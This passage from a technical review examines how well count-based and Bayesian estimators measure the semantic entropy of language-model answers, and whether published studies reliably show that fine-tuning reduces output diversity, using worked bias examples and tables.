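| Question set | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid, which also uses the entailments between answers, had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and question set. The gain was smaller where answers varied less. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.30 for Gemma-2 and from 0.09 to 0.06 for Gemma-3. On BioASQ, the typical error for Mistral fell from 1.43 to 0.85 nats, but an error of 0.85 nats is still a factor of 2.3 in the effective number of meanings.

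Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, compared estimates of the number of meanings instead of the entropy. Their method, SHADE, combines a Good-Turing estimate that uses both singletons and doubletons with a count from the entailment graph. If the estimated coverage is high, it takes a weighted average of the two. If coverage is low, it takes approximately the larger one. They used four models and five question sets, again with 100 answers as the reference. The average errors, in meanings, were:

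| Answers per question | Plug-in (meanings observed) | Hybrid | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

SHADE has a clear lead with five answers, but a lead of only 0.05 with ten. Its error also rose from 2.83 with eight answers to 3.01 with ten, although more answers should reduce it. Pan and colleagues attribute such reversals to pooling very different prompts. Whatever the cause, the lead at ten answers is hard to interpret because it is much smaller than this 0.18 rise in error.

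The questions in these tests ask for short factual answers, while much of the concern about lost diversity is about stories, advice and opinions. Nearly all the models were also fine-tuned. The SHADE test includes a base model, OPT-6.7B, but the published errors combine its results with those of the other models, so neither test shows how accurate the estimates are for base models, whose answers are likely to be more varied.

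### When the reference is also too low

The reference in McCabe and colleagues' test is an estimate based on the rescaled string probabilities of the 100 answers. Rescaling assigns the missing mass to meanings already seen. They acknowledge that this method underestimates entropy in the same way as the plug-in estimate, and they found that the two give nearly identical probabilities on average. The reference is therefore close to a plug-in estimate from 100 answers.

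This could reverse the ranking of methods. Suppose a model's answers have 1,000 equally likely meanings, so the true entropy is 6.91 nats. The reference would be about 4.54 nats. With ten answers, the plug-in estimate would be about 2.30 nats, a squared error of 5.0 against the reference. An estimator that returned the true entropy would have a squared error of 5.6 and would rank below the plug-in estimate.

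To support their choice, McCabe and colleagues measured how much each batch of ten answers changed the estimated distribution, and found that the changes became small well before the 100th answer. But an estimate can change slowly while it is still far from the truth. In the example with 1,000 meanings, the plug-in estimate rises by only 0.1 nats between the 90th and the 100th answer, when it is still 2.4 nats below the true entropy.

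The reference, a plug-in estimate from 100 answers, is probably adequate for most simple factual questions. If a question has at most 20 possible meanings, Paninski's limit implies that the estimate is at most 0.17 nats too low on average. For 722 meanings, the limit is 2.1 nats. Even if the reference is too low, the finding that plug-in estimates from ten answers are too low still holds, since a higher reference would make the shortfall larger. The exact sizes of the improvements are less certain, especially on POTATO and BioASQ.

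Another problem with the SHADE test is that Pan and colleagues took their smaller samples from the same 100 answers that formed the reference. A sample of 50 answers makes up half of the reference, so the two agree more closely than independent samples would. The number of meanings is also harder to estimate than the entropy, since a model's possible answers might include thousands of extremely rare meanings.

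For the entropy of exact strings, researchers could test count-based estimators on a real model against a better reference than another count-based estimate. They could draw thousands of short answers from an open-weight model, estimate the entropy from their log-probabilities, and see how close each count-based method comes with only ten answers. They could also restrict the model to a fixed list of answers and calculate the entropy from the probability of each.

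### Errors in grouping the answers

Every method in these tests starts from groups of answers, so errors in the grouping affect all of them. To measure such errors, McCabe and colleagues had a person group GPT-4o-mini's answers to the POTATO questions. They checked how often the classifier agreed with the person about whether two answers meant the same thing. Agreement was 85% for questions where the person found several meanings and 89% where the person found only one. A prompted language model did no better, with 84% and 80%.

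Corrections for unseen meanings can increase the effect of a grouping error. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, but the classifier puts one of them in its own group. The true entropy may be zero, but the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats and the Chao-Shen estimate is 0.53. The Chao-Shen estimate is higher because the misplaced answer counts as a singleton, and singletons are taken as evidence of further unseen meanings.

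Comparing an estimate from ten answers with a reference from a hundred does not reveal this error, because the same classifier groups both sets. If it splits one meaning into several, the reference rises too, and an estimator may move closer to the reference but further from the true entropy. McCabe and colleagues kept the grouping fixed in their comparison and note that too many splits could raise the final estimate above the true value, even though the plug-in formula biases it downward.

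### Finding wrong answers is a different task

Most language-model tests use AUROC to score how well an entropy estimate identifies wrong answers. That score is only weakly linked to the estimate's accuracy.

In McCabe and colleagues' study, the Chao-Shen estimate was closer to the reference than the plug-in estimate in all twenty combinations, but the two were statistically indistinguishable at finding wrong answers. The hybrid entropy estimate did better than both. Two of the three leading methods estimated the number of meanings rather than entropy.

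McCabe and Huang got similar results with five models and six question sets. Counting meanings from the entailment graph again worked best, followed by a version of SENECA that also uses the graph, and then ordinary SENECA, which beat the plug-in estimate. Their conclusion that better entropy estimation improves the detection of wrong answers is plausible, but the success of the count suggests that accurate entropy is not what matters most for this task.

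The two tasks differ more clearly in the SHADE results. With ten answers, the plug-in estimate had the highest average AUROC, 0.705 against 0.694 for SHADE, although the number of meanings it implies was further from the reference. The same table lists discrete semantic entropy at 0.649, even though Pan and colleagues' definition makes it the same as the plug-in estimate. They do not explain this gap of 0.056, which is larger than any difference between the five leading methods, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

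Ma and Yang tested four models on three question sets, with 200 questions for each combination and ten answers per question. Their method scored higher than the plug-in estimate in nine of the twelve combinations, but the average gain was only 0.004. One would expect a small gain, because both methods use only the counts and rank most patterns of counts in a similar order. When all ten answers differ, their method gives 3.22 nats, or exactly 25 effective meanings, because they assumed that 25 were possible.

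Their test is still closer to measuring diversity than the others are. They labelled a question as a hallucination if 50 further answers differed too much, on average, from one low-temperature answer. They did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would pass. The test therefore measures how well ten answers predict how much 50 others will vary, though it reduces that variation to a yes-or-no label.

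Entropy can also be high without any error when a question has many correct answers. If someone asks for a piece by Beethoven, a model that names a different one each time has high entropy but may never be wrong. A method that gave this question a low score would help find errors but would be useless for measuring diversity.

### No test of NSB or PYM on model answers

None of these four language-model studies includes NSB or PYM. The Bayesian method of Ciosek and colleagues uses a different prior and needs string probabilities, and they tested it only on finding wrong answers. The evidence on NSB and PYM in the comparisons above comes from words and simulations:

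| Comparison | Fewest draws | Reference | NSB | PYM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, word counts | 100 | Exact | Yes | No |
| Arora and colleagues, simulations | 10 | Exact | Yes | No |
| *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator*, simulations | 200 | Exact | No | Yes |
| Ma and Yang, *Moby Dick* | About 10 | Exact for the novel | No | No |
| McCabe and Huang, simulations | 10 | Exact | No | No |
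| McCabe and colleagues, model answers | 5 | 100 answers | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues, model answers | 5 | 100 answers | No | No |

The second row is the closest evidence for NSB. With ten draws, NSB had the lowest bias for a Zipf distribution on 1,000 classes, but Chao-Shen did better for a Zipf distribution on 100 classes. There is no similar evidence for PYM at that sample size.

Filling the gap would not require new answers from the models. PYM uses only the counts that these studies have already collected, and NSB uses those counts and an assumed number of possible meanings.

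## Deciding whether fine-tuning has reduced diversity

To find out whether fine-tuning has narrowed a model's outputs, researchers estimate the entropy before and after training and subtract. The error in the result is the difference between two errors. If the estimate is too low by b₀ on average for the base model and by b₁ for the fine-tuned model, then

average measured fall = true fall − (b₀ − b₁).

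Equal sample sizes don't guarantee that the biases cancel, though this method is often defended on that basis. The biases cancel only if b₀ equals b₁, and bias depends on the number of possible outcomes as well as the number of draws, as *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) points out. Fine-tuning may well change the number of possible outcomes.

The error is sometimes tolerable. If a model goes from 20 equally likely answers to 10, its entropy falls by 0.69 nats, and plug-in estimates from 50 draws fall by 0.57 on average. The estimates are much worse for other changes.

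### Three comparisons with equal samples

The average plug-in estimate has an exact formula. Pick any one of the n draws. It belongs to class i with probability pᵢ, and that class then has 1 + Yᵢ appearances, where Yᵢ counts its appearances among the other n − 1 draws. Therefore

E[Ĥ] = ln n − Σ pᵢ E[ln(1 + Yᵢ)].

The table applies this formula to three pairs of models, with all entropies in nats:

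| | Draws | Before: true | Before: plug-in | After: true | After: plug-in | True fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 50 | 3.00 | 2.78 | 3.00 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Missed loss | 100 | 13.82 | 4.605 | 9.21 | 4.598 | 4.61 | 0.007 |
| Understated loss | 100 | 6.91 | 4.54 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 5.89 | 3.98 |

In the false-alarm example, the base model has 20 equally likely answers. The fine-tuned model gives one answer 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 333 others. For the base model, the average of ln(1 + Y) is 1.129 for every answer, so the plug-in estimate averages 3.912 − 1.129 = 2.783. For the fine-tuned model, the average is 3.408 for the common answer and 0.040 for each of the others, so the estimate averages 3.912 − 0.6 × 3.408 − 0.4 × 0.040 = 1.851.

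Fifty draws reveal nearly all of the base model's answers. Only about 20 of the fine-tuned model's draws give something other than its most common answer, so they can reveal at most about 20 of the 333 other answers. The estimated effective number of answers therefore falls from 16 to 6.4, although the true number is 20 for both models. The Miller-Madow correction hardly helps, because it depends on the number of distinct answers in the sample, which averages 18.5 for the base model and 20.4 for the fine-tuned one. After the correction, the estimated entropy still falls by 0.91 nats.

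The fine-tuned model is still more repetitive. Two of its answers match 36% of the time, compared with 5% for the base model. A researcher could correctly report that users now see the same answer more often, even though entropy has not fallen.

In the example of a missed loss, a model goes from a million equally likely outputs to 10,000, losing 99% of them. Yet 100 draws from either model contain few or no repeats. About 61% of the time, neither sample contains a repeat, and both entropy estimates are exactly ln 100, the highest value possible with 100 draws. With 1,000 draws, the average measured fall in entropy is still only 0.07 nats.

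The plug-in estimate can understate a loss of diversity. In one example, a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it gives a single output 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 1,000 others. The plug-in estimate is 2.37 nats too low before fine-tuning and 0.46 nats too low afterwards, so the measured fall in entropy is 1.91 nats too small. The effective number of outputs shrinks by a factor of about 360, but the factor calculated from the estimates is 54.

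### Why more prompts do not solve the problem

Studies usually average their results over hundreds of prompts, which reduces the random error but not the bias. In the false-alarm example, the measured fall in entropy for one prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.31 nats. With 100 such prompts, a 95% confidence interval for the average fall would run from about 0.87 to 0.99 nats. A significance test would then give overwhelming evidence that entropy fell, although it did not.

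A researcher limited to 5,000 draws from each model could use 10 prompts with 500 draws each instead of 100 prompts with 50. In the false alarm, this reduces the average measured fall from 0.93 to 0.33 nats, but ten prompts may represent the model's behaviour poorly.

More prompts help if the measure is unbiased. Suppose the missed loss occurs on each of 500 prompts, with 100 draws per prompt. This gives about 2.5 million pairs of outputs to the same prompt, of which around 2.5 should match before fine-tuning and around 250 afterwards. Counting matches across all prompts reveals the loss clearly, while the average plug-in estimates still differ by only 0.007 nats.

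### How a shared prior can mislead

Bayesian estimates can also create or hide a difference, because one prior may suit one model's tail better than the other's. Suppose a base model spreads half its probability evenly over 250 outputs and half evenly over a million others, and its fine-tuned version has 1,000 equally likely outputs. Fine-tuning has then reduced the entropy by 3.45 nats. As an earlier section showed, 100 draws from either model typically contain about 90 outputs that appear once and five that appear twice. If the two samples have the same counts, any method that uses one prior for both models gives them the same estimate. Giving the NSB estimator the correct number of classes for each model recovers only about 0.8 nats of the fall.

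The false alarm shows the opposite error. A typical sample of 50 from the base model contains 19 of its 20 answers, each between one and six times. A typical sample from the fine-tuned model contains the favourite 30 times and 20 other answers once each. The table gives estimates for these samples from two Pitman-Yor priors, with the concentration chosen to make each sample as probable as possible:

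| Prior | 20 equal answers (nats) | Favourite and 333 others (nats) | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0 (Dirichlet process) | 3.16 | 2.51 | 0.64 |
| Discount 0.5 (longer tail) | 3.52 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| True value | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Both priors include an endless tail of ever rarer answers. The base model has no such tail, so its entropy estimate is too high. The fine-tuned model has hundreds of equally rare answers, more than either prior predicts from these counts, so its estimate is too low. Assuming a longer tail makes the comparison worse, because it raises the base model's estimate by 0.36 nats and the fine-tuned model's by only 0.12. Averaging over the two discounts would not remove the apparent fall in entropy, since even the lower estimate for the base model is above the higher one for the fine-tuned model.

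A researcher could instead choose a separate prior for each model. But if they give the fine-tuned model's prior a shorter tail because they expect fine-tuning to remove rare outputs, part of the measured fall in entropy comes from that expectation rather than from the samples.

### Measures that studies have used

Published evidence that fine-tuning narrows outputs uses several kinds of measurement, and the bias affects them differently. The table compares two studies from earlier sections with *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers programs and stories.

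| Study | Draws | What counts as different | Measure | Allowance for sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | 16 per prompt | Degree of similarity in meaning, wording or logic | Average distance between pairs; Vendi score | Not needed for pairs; none for Vendi |
| Springer and colleagues | Number of stories not stated | One-word labels for eight attributes | Plug-in entropy | None |
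| Shypula and colleagues, programs | 32 per prompt | Behaviour on a set of test inputs | Share of draws that are distinct working programs | Pairwise measure when sample sizes differ |

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. Their main measure of diversity in meaning is the average distance between the *embeddings* of pairs of answers, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's content.

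They compared three lines of training. The Think models learned from the reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct models then learned from a wider range of sources. Both lines also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are percentages of the base model's average distance:

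| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Distance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the typical answers became more alike. The average distance between pairs has the same expected value at any sample size, so using only 16 draws does not bias it. The choice of temperature does not explain the result, since changing the base model's settings from the recommended ones to the study's reduced its average distance by only 11%. The measure cannot show whether rare answers disappeared, because they occur in few pairs.

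The *Vendi score*, which Karouzos and colleagues also report, depends on sample size. To compute it, you make a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, divide each entry by the number of answers, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. The score is 1 when the answers are identical and 16 when 16 answers have nothing in common. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the average logarithm of this score never falls as the sample grows. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the score was still rising at 20,000 images.

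On creative writing, the Olmo 3 base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, and the final Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. The average distance between pairs of stories was 0.54 for the base model and about 0.20 for the other two. If every pair were that far apart, the scores would be 7.9 and 2.7 with 16 samples, but 23.3 and 4.1 with 100. The ratio of the base model's score to the fine-tuned models' score would nearly double, from 2.9 to 5.7, even though the models were the same. The published scores therefore probably understate the loss of diversity.

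### Narrower answers or fewer mistakes

A model can also lose diversity by making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among correct answers only, on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They report that 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, 38% on a set of programming problems called MBPP, and less than 10% on another set, HumanEval. Shares calculated from their averages for the two final models are higher, at 91–95% for instructions and 62–65% for MBPP, so the exact shares are uncertain.

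The HumanEval figure is particularly weak evidence. The distance between correct answers can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers among the 16. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once, so its average comes from at most 23 problems, while the final Think model solved nearly 96% at least once. The two averages therefore cover largely different problems, and those the base model could solve may allow less variety.

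Shypula and colleagues include correctness in their diversity measure. They wrote 108 prompts that describe a program's input but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the tests. *Effective semantic diversity* is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

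By this measure, reinforcement learning increased diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, with an effect size of 2.5 standard deviations. Among valid programs only, it reduced diversity, with an effect size of −3.1. The models trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves more when they wrote valid programs, but they wrote so many more of them that 32 attempts produced more distinct programs. The first result is more relevant to someone who wants many usable programs, and the second to someone who wants to know whether training narrowed the model's range of ideas.

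The share of distinct programs also depends on the number of draws. Shypula and colleagues point out that it approaches zero as the sample grows if the number of possible programs is limited. They therefore keep the sample at 32 for the main comparison and use pairs when the number of valid programs differs between models. A fixed sample size allows a fair comparison of how many distinct programs each model gives in 32 attempts, but the ranking may change with more attempts. In the false alarm, 50 draws contain an average of 18.5 distinct answers before fine-tuning and 20.4 after, while 5,000 draws would contain 20 before and about 333 after.

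### Entropy over story labels

Springer and colleagues used plug-in entropy, so the three cases above apply most directly to their study. They asked models for stories that begin "Once upon a time" and had another language model label eight attributes of each story. They then calculated the entropy of each attribute and averaged the eight values. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models had higher entropy, but larger fine-tuned models generally had lower entropy.

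They also tested a remedy in which models learned during pretraining to write short tags describing a passage before writing the passage. Fine-tuning then taught the models to respond to the tags but largely left their choice of tags unchanged. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which avoided about 85% of the drop.

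Interpreting these figures requires knowing the number of stories, which the paper does not give. If the entropies are in bits, as they are elsewhere in the paper's appendix, an average of 8.56 requires at least 378 stories, because a plug-in estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size. With 500 stories, the estimates of 8.56 and 8.30 would both be close to the maximum of 8.97 bits, and the new method might have closed much less of the true gap than they suggest. This would be a much smaller concern with 50,000 stories.

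The choice of labelling model also matters. When Springer and colleagues used GPT-5.4, the entropy gap between the two fine-tuned models shrank from 1.42 to 0.71, though the new method still had the higher entropy at every temperature. The entropy of GPT-5.4's labels for the ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 7.39 at temperature 1 to 6.41 at temperature 1.1. Higher temperatures should make the text more varied, so perhaps many incoherent stories received the same few labels.

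### Whether reinforcement learning is a special cause

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. The 2023 follow-up that questioned this calculated the entropy of the next token directly from the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned, instead of estimating it from samples. It used five prompts asking for a random number. Because the service returned only some of the probabilities, the follow-up also gave an upper limit on the entropy, assuming that the remaining probability was spread evenly over all tokens other than the numbers from 0 to 100. Using the probabilities directly avoids sampling bias, but the results cover only one token and a few prompts.

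The follow-up also offered a theoretical argument based on the penalty that RLHF usually includes for moving too far from the base model. This penalty limits how much the entropy can fall, and ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent. The post acknowledges that the limit may be too loose to matter in practice. The Olmo 3 results suggest that the penalty isn't the whole explanation, because the RL-Zero models were trained without it and still kept 93% of the base model's pairwise distance. But their rewards came largely from automatic checks, so these results provide little evidence about training on human preferences.

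Next-token results may also not carry over to complete answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures next-token diversity and complete-answer diversity separately, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently. The evidence so far fits the view that the data and the details of training affect diversity more than whether a stage uses reinforcement learning.

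### Checks on the two samples

The comparison should use the same number of draws, the same sampling settings and the same rules for grouping answers for both models. Unequal sample sizes can make the estimated entropy fall even when the true entropy hasn't changed. For a model with 1,000 equally likely outputs, the plug-in estimate averages 4.54 nats with 100 draws and 3.88 with 50, so halving the sample lowers it by 0.66 nats on average. The draws should also be independent. When a model writes 32 stories in one conversation, each story can influence the next, so they provide less information than 32 stories from separate conversations.

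Plotting the estimates against sample size is a simple way to detect bias. The researcher recalculates both entropies from random subsets of the draws and looks at whether the gap between them has settled. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) uses simulations in a similar way, to find how many draws per class an estimator needs before its result stops depending on the sample size. In the false alarm, the gap nearly disappears:

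| Draws per model | Before (nats) | After (nats) | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.78 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 0.03 |

If the gap between the two entropy estimates is still changing at the largest sample size, it is not a reliable measure of the loss of diversity. A stable gap is better evidence but not proof. In the example where the loss was missed, the gap stays near zero at every sample size up to 100 because neither sample contains enough repeated outputs.

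Reporting coverage and coincidences for both models helps to distinguish these situations. The table gives approximate averages, with coverage from the Good-Turing estimate:

| | Coverage before | Coverage after | Coincidences before | Coincidences after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, 50 draws | 0.92 | 0.62 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Missed loss, 100 draws | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Understated loss, 100 draws | 0.09 | 0.90 | 4.8 | 89 |

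In the false alarm, the drop in coverage suggests that many of the fine-tuned model's answers are missing from the sample. In the understated loss, the base model has the low coverage, so its entropy is probably underestimated more than the fine-tuned model's, and the real loss is probably larger than the measured one. In the missed loss, coverage is near zero for both models, so the lack of a measured fall in entropy is not evidence that diversity survived.

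It also helps to compare several estimators and assumptions about the tail. Arora and colleagues found that differences between estimators tended to lose statistical significance in larger samples, as all the estimates approached the true entropy. If the conclusion about whether entropy fell depends on which reasonable prior is used, the question can't be settled from that sample. Agreement between priors is less conclusive, because the estimates under both priors in the earlier table fell when the true entropy had not.

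The match probability, which can be estimated without bias, is worth reporting alongside entropy. If it rises, the model's common answers have become more dominant.

### Putting limits on the loss

To show that fine-tuning reduced entropy, a researcher needs a lower bound on the base model's entropy that is higher than an upper bound on the fine-tuned model's entropy. Any sample gives a lower bound, but an upper bound also requires a limit on the number of possible outputs.

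In the example of the understated loss, a researcher who knows that the fine-tuned model has at most 1,001 possible outputs can show that entropy fell without relying on a prior. The base model's plug-in estimate of 4.54 nats gives a lower limit of 3.41 nats on its entropy at 95% confidence. If the fine-tuned model gives its main output in 90 of 100 draws, a standard interval puts that output's probability at 0.82 or more. The fine-tuned model's entropy is highest if the remaining 0.18 is spread evenly over the other 1,000 outputs, which gives an upper limit of 1.71 nats. Entropy therefore fell by at least 1.7 nats, with more than 90% confidence. The true fall, 5.9 nats, is much larger.

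For free text, the researcher can get such a limit by choosing a fixed list of classes in advance, such as 20 genres and "other". With those classes, the conclusion applies only to variety of genre. One-word labels with no fixed list, like those in Springer and colleagues' main test, set no such limit.

### Testing the procedure on a known distribution

A researcher can also run the whole procedure on distributions whose entropy is known. Simulated counts are enough to test the estimator. The simulation should use the same number of draws and prompts as the real study, and include pairs of distributions with equal entropy but different shapes, like the pair in the false alarm. Comparing two batches of answers from one model is a weaker test because both batches have the same bias, which cancels. The procedure then passes even if it would fail on two different models.

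Testing the grouping or labelling step requires text, such as a set of stories with known proportions of each genre. The researcher can run the labelling model on the stories and compare the resulting entropy with the correct value. The set should include the kinds of text that both the base and fine-tuned models produce, because the labelling model may handle a base model's rambling stories differently from a fine-tuned model's tidy ones.

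Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the topic entropy of the models' own stories rose and fell with that of the training stories. This shows that their labels can detect a known change in variety, at least when the number of topics is small. The experiment does not test how well the method measures a base model's longer tail of rare topics.
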